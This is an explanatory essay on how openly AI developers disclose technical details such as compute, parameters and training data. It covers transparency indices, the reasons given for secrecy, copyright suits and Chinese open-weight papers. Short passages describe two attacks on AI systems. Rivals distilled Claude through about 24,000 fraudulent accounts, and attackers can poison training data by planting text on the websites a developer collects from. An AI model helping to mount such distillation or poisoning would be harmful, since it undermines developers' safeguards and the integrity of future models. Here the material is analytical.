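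Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed least about the models that probably used the most compute. They relied on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates compute for models whose developers do not publish it. The pattern is plausible but rough. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, disclosed as little about compute as OpenAI did, so huge training runs are not the only reason developers withhold this information. The estimates are also least certain for the companies that disclose least. Still, the two companies that answered every compute question had trained their models with relatively little compute, so they would not be the first places to look for a breach of a compute limit.

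*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar gap in the documentation of 39 models. Compute and energy had an average score of 11.5%, the lowest of any area, while training and data averaged 48.4%. Architecture and related properties averaged 97%, far above what the Index would suggest, probably because the two projects chose different models and asked different questions.

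### How much of the fall is real

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but about 11 of those points come from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies or groups from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, including the top scorer of 2024, a coding-model project backed by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The nine scored in both years fell by 6 points, from an average of 55.3 to 49.2. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5, which brought the overall average down to 40.69.

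The 6-point fall hides much larger falls at some companies, because IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16. The other seven companies all lost points, and the median of the nine fell from 55 to 41. The decline is clearer among frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 44.5 in 2023 and 51.8 in 2024, then fell to 38.3 in 2025, below their 2023 average.

The 2024 scores were also unusually high. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that information companies released for the Index itself added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44, much closer to the figures for 2023 and 2025. Publishing this information was a real gain in openness, but it depended on companies agreeing to fill in a long form. Anthropic and Mistral filled it in for 2024 but not for 2025, so they may have lost some points without any change in their papers and model cards, although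 Anthropic still discussed its scores with the researchers at length.

The researchers also made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are modified and 9 are unchanged. Previously, a developer could earn a point by describing what its model could do in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues did not report rescoring the 2024 answers under the new rules, so the effect on the average is unknown. The harder test could account for much of the fall among the nine companies, but it would not explain why a company left out a fact it had given a year earlier.

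### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues list several such cases. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. Little information was lost, since OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was well known, but the provider's name was also easy to disclose.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, cut its disclosures more. In 2024 it reported that it had trained its model Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and it estimated the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for Jamba 1.6. It also gave less detail about hardware. It had previously listed 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips, but now gave a total of about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. AI21 Labs still has the third-highest score in the Index, so a company can score well even after it stops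 disclosing training compute, the figure that matters most for a compute limit.

Meta lost credit for several upstream items, including the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. Wan and colleagues also count its hardware disclosure as a step back, because Meta gave the number of chips for Llama 2 (16,000 Nvidia A100s) but only the type of chip and the total chip-hours (7.38 million) for Llama 4. That seems harsh, since chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating training compute.

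Mistral's score fell the most, from 55 to 18, partly because the researchers assessed a different kind of model. In 2024 they scored Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 they scored Mistral Medium 3, the company's new flagship, which had private weights and almost no technical description. Mistral's upstream score therefore fell from 15 points to none, although the company had not withdrawn anything it had published about the older model.

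### The same questions for successive models

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 to 41 open models released over several years. The indicators came from the 2025 edition and covered pre-training (the main stage, where a model learns to predict text). Within ten families of models, they compared each release with the one before. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Later releases lost credit 38 times and gained it 28 times. For compute, there were ten losses and six gains.

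Meta's Llama models show how the totals can mislead. Llama 1 scored 10 out of 24, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8. The score rose for Llama 3.1 because Meta described its hardware and data processing better. But Meta never went back to naming its data sources and giving the share of each, as it had in the Llama 1 paper.

This is some of the best evidence for a decline because Islam and Zaman asked the same questions throughout, but the decline they found is mild and uneven. They also gave credit for earlier documentation only if the developer explicitly stated that it still applied, so some of the losses may be cases where the developer didn't mention that nothing had changed. An AI model did the initial scoring, and Islam and Zaman both checked it. More importantly, they left out closed models such as GPT and Claude, where developers withhold the most.

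### Counts of notable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a different Stanford publication with a similar name, counts models instead of scoring companies. It uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch selects for reasons such as record-breaking results or historical importance. The list has 95 models from 2025. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of them and released it as open source for 4. They offered 45 of the models only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers without getting a copy of it.

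These counts show a trend towards tighter control over models. In 2020, according to Stanford HAI, notable models with open-source training code were about as common as those without it. But the counts are only a partial measure of technical openness, because a developer can describe a model thoroughly without releasing it, as Google did with PaLM. They also give a small research model the same weight as a flagship that cost a hundred times more.

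The largest parameter counts that developers report have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while estimates of training compute have kept rising. Stanford HAI notes that the reported counts probably understate the real growth, since several frontier developers have stopped disclosing model sizes. Some of the slowdown may be real, because the Chinchilla study had given developers a good reason to use extra compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters. But with the largest models missing from the data, nobody can tell from reported sizes how much of it is real.

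Another chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* covers a separate openness rating of 14 models by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only two, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, earned any points for disclosing their pre-training data, and neither comes from a frontier developer. Most of the other 12 had open weights.

### Why a safety grade measures something else

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) might appear to contradict all this. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and award letter grades, which the institute averages. In information sharing, one of the six areas, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−.

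None of the ten indicators in that area concerns a model's architecture, size, training data or compute. Two cover the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and the developer's specification of how the model should act. Five concern voluntary commitments, including the 2024 Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The rest cover reports of serious incidents, openness about extreme risks, and the company's stance on AI regulation.

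These are reasonable things to ask of a company that says it takes safety seriously, but a company can earn a good grade with little technical openness. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing but satisfied none of the nine compute indicators in the 2025 Transparency Index. DeepSeek satisfied four of the nine, more than any company except IBM and Writer, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a D−. DeepSeek's papers would be more useful for checking whether companies had kept to a limit on training compute, and Anthropic's would be more useful for learning how a company planned to handle a dangerous model.

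## Commercial and security reasons for withholding technical details

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, but did not say which reason applied to which detail. The reason affects how long secrecy is justified. A company that hides its model's size to stay ahead of rivals could publish the figure once the model is out of date, but a fact that would help somebody build a weapon should stay secret for much longer. Developers may also have reasons they do not announce, such as fear of lawsuits.

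### Sutskever's case against openness

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, explained the decision to withhold technical details to The Verge the day after GPT-4 came out (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that building GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, but expected that to change as models became capable of causing great harm. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

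Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) records a fuller version of the argument, which he gave to a Stanford audience the following month. He said the case for openness is that it stops a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology, and he thought this was a good enough reason to share weak models. But he imagined a future AI that could set up a biological research laboratory at a user's request, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He argued that releasing a model would become obviously irresponsible at some level of capability, though people could debate where that level was.

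The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its research for this reason or because it needed money from Microsoft. Sutskever answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason, and that the field was in "the competitive phase". His answer is good evidence about OpenAI's motives in 2023, because an executive has little to gain from playing down safety, the more respectable reason.

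Sutskever's safety argument also doesn't quite fit what OpenAI withheld. Both interviewers asked about closing off research, and he answered mostly about releasing models. Anyone with the weights of a dangerous model and enough hardware can run it the same day. The parameter count alone is almost useless, and even a complete description of the training method is useless without a great many chips. The danger of releasing the weights may justify keeping them private, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding the parameter count. When Vincent asked about training data, Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count, which sounds like a commercial reason.

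He also predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. More than three years later, several Chinese companies still release their best weights, and Meta still releases some. But the safety reason for withholding details has become much stronger since 2023. GPT-4 was a poor competitive programmer, while GPT-6.2 Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A company that withholds details today could reasonably cite safety, even if a company in 2023 could not.

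### What rivals gain from a published method

Discovering a good training method costs far more than copying one. DeepMind trained over 400 models for its Chinchilla study, and a competitor could apply the result as soon as it had read the paper. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A paper also saves rivals from spending money on dead ends by showing what has already worked at a large scale.

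In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which also quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

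DeepMind defended the changes and said it remained committed to advancing AI research. According to a fuller account by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, the company said that the rules spared researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This does not really answer the complaint, because DeepMind could publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and mathematics while holding back the few that would help a competitor build a better language model.

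The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. People who cannot publish their work have a grievance, but DeepMind's reply suggests that they described the rules more or less correctly. The article also reports that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily as it did. AlphaFold may be the wrong example, and the transformer paper a better one, because an embargo on strategic papers about generative AI might not have covered a biology project.

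A six-month embargo on strategic research makes commercial sense because it gives Google time to build an idea into its products before anyone else can use it, while still letting the researchers publish eventually. But it also suggests that these secrets lose their value quickly. Developers seldom publish the sizes even of models they have already replaced, and if six months is long enough to protect a strategic method, competition is a poor reason to withhold them.

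Some of the reported restrictions had little to do with methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats claims by researchers that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A competitor might use a paper about Gemini's poor results to sell its own products, but it would not learn how to build anything from it. If the claims are true, DeepMind was partly protecting its reputation, which is a much weaker justification for secrecy than protecting an expensive discovery.

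### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without reading any papers about it. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival can learn more if it also sees the model's reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning may contain hundreds of steps that the rival's model can learn to predict.

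In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not object to distillation as such, and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

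Hiding Claude's reasoning would have stopped only some of this distillation. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, which targeted reasoning and chain-of-thought data. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, aimed at agentic reasoning, tool use, and coding. MiniMax had over 13 million, aimed mainly at agentic coding and tool coordination. A company that sells a coding assistant has to let customers see the code, so it can't hide that output from a rival who pretends to be a customer. The number of exchanges is also a weak guide to the damage, because it doesn't measure how much the rivals' models improved.

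The threat of distillation is still a real reason to show users a summary instead of the full reasoning. It is not a reason to withhold a model's size, training compute or energy use, because a rival can copy Claude's answers without knowing those figures.

### Training data and copyright

When OpenAI released GPT-4, some people suspected that it had withheld details of the training data for legal reasons. Much of the text language models learn from is copyrighted, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. When Vincent asked Sutskever about this suspicion, Sutskever answered that training data is technology. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

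Two lawsuits soon showed how a published description of training data could help plaintiffs. In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI. They used the size of Books2, one of the two book collections in the GPT-3 paper, to estimate that it held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries had ever offered that many books online. About a week later, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, whose paper on the first Llama model had listed Books3 as a source. Other people had already traced that collection to a pirate site. OpenAI was sued even though it had described its books only vaguely, but Meta's more specific disclosure left the plaintiffs with less to work out.

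Bartz v. Anthropic shows how much money can be at stake. Three authors sued in 2024 over Anthropic's use of books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was fair use, which American copyright law permits. But he ruled that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated copies of books to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

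Under American law, a court can award a copyright owner between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without any proof of financial loss. For 500,000 books, damages could range from $375 million to $75 billion. A company that has trained a model on pirated books therefore has a reason not to publish a list of them, since copyright owners could use it to bring claims.

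Secrecy did not protect Anthropic, because the authors' lawyers obtained the facts through the court. But it probably delays some claims and prevents others, because people cannot easily sue over the use of their work if they don't know about it. There is little direct evidence that fear of copyright claims led any particular company to withhold its data, since a company would be unwise to admit it. This reason for secrecy differs from the cost of research, because protecting an expensive discovery encourages companies to make more discoveries, whereas hiding the use of pirated books mainly helps the company that used them.

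### Misuse and theft

People who want to misuse a model rarely need to know how its developer built it. Technical details are dangerous mainly if they reach another large company or a government, because only they could train a comparable model. The misuse argument for withholding these details is therefore largely about keeping them from rivals, including foreign ones.

Training data is a partial exception. If a developer names the websites it collects text from, an attacker can plant text there to influence the next model, a technique called data poisoning. A developer could give this risk as a reason to keep its sources private. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) counts it as a reason for disclosure, since outsiders who know the sources can look for tampering. Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more probably depends on how precisely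 the developer names its sources. An attacker learns almost nothing from the name "Common Crawl", because that dataset covers so much of the web.

Secrecy about data can also make misuse and accidents harder to prevent. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that he wanted to know what data GPT-4 was trained on so that people could tell where it would fail. He compared the model to a self-driving car trained without examples of snow. Sutskever accepted that letting more people study the models would reveal more about them, and noted that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions.

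Theft by a foreign government is a more serious worry, but the benefit of secrecy again depends on which details are withheld. Hiding a model's parameter count protects nothing if spies copy the weights, because they can then count the parameters themselves. Withholding training methods does make them harder for a competing state to obtain, provided that the company can keep its secrets, because a foreign laboratory has to steal or rediscover a method that it could otherwise simply read.

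It isn't clear how well AI companies secure the details they withhold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues describe weights as high-value assets and list precautions, such as access controls and detecting disloyal employees, that leading developers may or may not take. Because of this uncertainty, they want developers to publish more about their security practices. If a company's security is poor, withholding details keeps them from the public and from honest researchers, but perhaps not from a determined intelligence agency.

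### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some research results are dangerous regardless of how the model that found them was built. In 2026 frontier models became very good at finding weaknesses in encryption. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A faster way to solve one of those problems would help anyone who knew it to read other people's secrets until the affected systems switched to different encryption.

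Anthropic did publish its first results, in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world was already replacing older encryption with post-quantum methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Attacks made now would show which of the new methods deserved trust.

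On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and they promised to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They also said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave outsiders some confirmation by calling the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026).

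The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had meanwhile asked the companies to do more than keep quiet about this work. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause it, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials and companies had been discussing the problem since the summer, but the public heard nothing for months.

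VandeHei found it unclear whether everyone complied. A day later, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters also reported, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that the agency was considering requiring security clearances and a first look at any significant findings. The joint statement does not mention a pause. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption, so any pause either exempted finished work or did not cover all cryptography.

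*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports part of the government's approach. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, favors careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so less research means less reason for trust. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and if a hostile government is going to find the same weakness anyway, a pause only delays defenders in finding it. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

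The officials who feared theft could reasonably reply that a company that finds a weakness has created something for spies to steal. Which side is right depends largely on how far ahead the American companies are and how well they guard their work. If Chinese laboratories would need years to make the same discoveries, a pause could give defenders time to replace the vulnerable systems. If they would need only a few months, a pause would gain very little time, and defenders would lose the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser approvingly in their statement, even though both had reportedly stopped the work. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions.

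Goldwasser and the NSA both accept that the companies should not publish the details yet, and it is hard to disagree. This is probably the best argument for secrecy in the recent history of AI, but it only supports withholding a specific discovery and perhaps the methods behind it. OpenAI could publish the size of the model that made the discovery without revealing where the weakness is. Anthropic's different decisions in July and December also suggest that a developer can judge each finding by the harm that publishing it would do, without adopting a general rule against publication.

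### Which reason covers which detail

The table shows who could gain what from each kind of disclosure, assuming a foreign state already has enough chips to train a large model.

| Item | What a rival company could gain | What an attacker or foreign state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | A discovery without the cost of research | The same |
| Architecture | Some savings on research | Some savings on research |
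| Parameters | An estimate of what the model costs to run | Very little |
| Sources of training data | Ideas about which data to buy or collect | Places to plant misleading text |
| Training compute | A clue to the developer's budget and efficiency | A rough target for its own programme |
| Energy use | An estimate of training compute | The same estimate |
| Full reasoning text | Good material for distillation | Good material for distillation |
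| Weights | The whole model | The whole model, with removable safeguards |
| Details of an encryption flaw | Very little | A way to attack systems still in use |

Developers have the strongest case for keeping training methods private, on both commercial and security grounds. They have a weaker, commercial case for withholding the parameter count. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 40 billion active parameters needs roughly 80 billion operations to produce one token. A rival who knows this and the price of chips can estimate what the model costs to run. By comparing that estimate with what customers pay, the rival can guess the developer's profit and work out how far it would have to cut its own prices to win those customers over. Revealing the parameter count poses no obvious danger to the public.

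Secrecy about energy use is harder to defend, because the figure would help a rival mostly by revealing the training compute. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Someone who knew only that figure and the type of chip could estimate the number of operations, probably to within a factor of two, since the main unknown is how efficiently the chips ran. A company that wants to hide its training compute therefore has to be careful about disclosing energy use too, but it has no good reason to withhold the energy figure unless it has one for withholding the compute.

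Disclosing how much compute was used to train a model can help competitors. If one of two companies with equally capable models discloses that it used half as much compute as the other, its rival learns that a better method exists and may put more people to work on finding it, though it still doesn't know what the method is. The total would also give investors and competitors a clue to how much the company had spent. If the company also disclosed the number of training tokens, anyone could divide the compute by six times that number to estimate the model's active parameters, and then estimate its running costs.

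Competitors and foreign governments would gain only modestly from learning a model's training compute, and companies do not always seem worried about disclosing it. OpenAI told the press that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run yet, so it apparently does not consider the scale of its training too sensitive to mention when the scale is impressive. A foreign government might like to know how much compute is enough to reach a given level of ability, but it can estimate this from the model's performance. An exact figure would improve that estimate but would not give the government more chips.

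### Could developers publish more at little cost?

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that AI companies could become more open without giving up much, if any, security or competitive advantage. They published their report in June 2025, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked three academics to advise the state on governing generative AI. They accept that disclosure can conflict with security, trade secrets and other interests, but they strongly believe that the industry is "not at the Pareto frontier", meaning that it has not reached the point where more of one good thing requires less of another.

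They support this with separate rules for security and trade secrets. To protect security, a developer can publish general facts about a model's risks, especially those already demonstrated in other models, and warn affected parties about a specific flaw before telling everyone else. To protect trade secrets, it can publish what its competitors already know and give more sensitive facts to the government in confidence. They also point out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so reporting it would not cost much.

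This is persuasive for much of what companies withhold, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues ask for more openness mainly about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models in use, rather than about model size or compute. Their rules may well cover training compute too, but that requires a separate argument.

The best argument for withholding details that seem harmless is that a company cannot easily tell which ones are. It doesn't know exactly what its competitors know, and facts that reveal nothing on their own can reveal a lot together. In OpenAI's graphs of GPT-4's performance, for example, disclosing the compute of one small model would have let readers work out the compute of GPT-4. A developer also cannot take back a training method that its rivals have read. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note that computer security experts distrust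 "security through obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because nobody knows how it works, but a software company can fix a flaw after someone publishes it.

A cautious company could justify withholding almost anything by arguing that rivals might deduce something else from it, so the argument's strength depends on what they could deduce. The company has a good reason to withhold a harmless-looking number if it would help a rival reconstruct a training method. The reason is weaker if the rival could only work out the training compute, because the case for hiding compute is itself fairly weak.

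Companies have a simpler reason to withhold even facts that would do them little harm, which is that the first to publish gives its competitors information and gets none in return. A developer might refuse to be the first to disclose its training compute even if it would be happy for every company to do so.

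## What Chinese open-weight developers reveal and withhold

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have each let the public download some of their best models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have written long papers about how they built theirs. The papers describe architecture in about as much detail as OpenAI did in 2020, but they are vague about training data, and some of the newest releases are also vague about compute.

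### What anyone can learn from the weights

A developer that runs its model only on its own servers controls what outsiders can learn about it. If the developer releases the weights, it loses much of that control and can no longer hide the model's size, for example. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, compares one of them with four other open-weight models and three closed ones. Its table lists total parameters for every open-weight model, from 375 billion to 975 billion, but leaves those entries blank for the closed ones.

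Developers who release a model's weights must also reveal its architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for its July 2026 flagship, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, with 104 billion active. Each layer but one contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to 16 of them. If Moonshot had misstated these figures, users would have noticed as soon as they tried to load the file. Sebastian Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares ten open-weight architectures from January and February 2026 alone, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Almost no architectural details are public for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

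People who download a model can also run any test they like on it. They can repeatedly ask it for help with a weapon without risking an account ban. They can read all of its reasoning, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show only summaries. They can train it further to see how easily that removes its safeguards. They also know that the developer has not changed the model between tests.

Few people can do this with the largest models on their own machines. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in four bits each, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Meta used for Llama 3. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A university can rent time from a hosting company instead, but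 must then trust the host to run the model correctly.

### What the weights leave out

A model's weights are produced by training but don't contain a record of it. A tester can sometimes get a model to recite a passage it has memorised, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. But nobody can recover the full list of sources this way, and a model's failure to recite a book doesn't show that the book was left out.

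Developers rarely describe their training data themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the American research institute Ai2. He classes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Meta as open-weights developers. Nvidia falls in between because it publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

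The file also doesn't include the number of training tokens, so it provides only one of the two inputs to the rule of six. For K3, the file shows that the model has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and if it trained it on 45 trillion, it used about 2.8 × 10²⁵. Either token count would be reasonable for a model of this kind.

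Outsiders can see even less of the experiments that came before the final training run. According to The Decoder, Moonshot claims that K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. To check this, an outsider would need results for smaller versions of the old and new designs at several levels of compute. The finished weights don't contain those results or show how many other designs Moonshot tried and abandoned.

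A company can also keep one version of a model and release another. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, before releasing the model's weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33%. The public can test the weaker version, but apparently only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%, which would be of more interest to someone looking for dangerous capabilities.

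### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

A developer that releases both the weights and a detailed paper gives outsiders more to check. In December 2024, DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which includes a table showing that the full training run cost $5.576 million. The figure seemed remarkably low for a model that performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives the compute:

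6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that this stage took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by the time gives the speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

The H800's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. So the chips ran at about 35% of their peak, which is plausible. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 30.84 million chip-hours) also give about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, on H100 chips with the same peak. Google reached 57.8% of peak with PaLM, but on different hardware.

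The comparison with the 16-bit peak slightly overstates how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, at which the H800 is twice as fast, so the chips reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak. This low figure is plausible because some of the work still needed higher precision. A mixture-of-experts model also sends a lot of data between chips, and Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to comply with American export rules.

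But the low percentage makes the check less strict. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on twice as many tokens in the same number of chip-hours, the chips would have run at 35% of their 8-bit peak, which is not impossible. A larger false claim would fail the check. If DeepSeek had reported only a fifth as many chip-hours, each chip would have needed to run at about 87% of its 8-bit peak, far beyond what large training runs achieve.

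The other figures are also consistent. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion. That would take 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips, which fits the report's "less than two months". Preparing the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the later stages of training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

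DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong. Anyone can confirm the 37 billion active parameters from the weights, but DeepSeek is the only source for the token count and the chip-hours. If it had understated both by the same factor, the implied chip speed would look just as plausible.

The $5.576 million is also much less than DeepSeek spent on developing V3. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data from that figure. DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason using output from one of its R1 models, and the 5,000 chip-hours of later training presumably don't include the compute used to build that model. The V3 report would be very useful for a limit on the compute in a single training run, but no help with a limit on a company's total research compute.

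### What the newer papers disclose

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is even more detailed about architecture. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 61 layers, each with 385 experts, one of which processes every token. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. Across all layers, the experts therefore contain about 1.55 trillion of the 1.6 trillion parameters that DeepSeek reports. Very few papers from American frontier developers since 2023 give enough detail for a calculation like this.

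DeepSeek and Moonshot have also disclosed token counts for several models, which allow estimates of the compute used in the main training stage. The figures for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), and the compute estimates in the last column use the rule of six.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
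| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Even V4-Pro used about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out nearly two years earlier. The estimate is probably a little low, because DeepSeek trained V4 partly on texts of up to a million tokens, and the rule of six leaves out the extra compute that attention needs on long texts.

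DeepSeek is much less open about data. It says the training text for V4 includes mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It also says it filtered out automatically generated web pages and gave special attention to scientific papers, but its section on data doesn't name the sources or give the share of each category.

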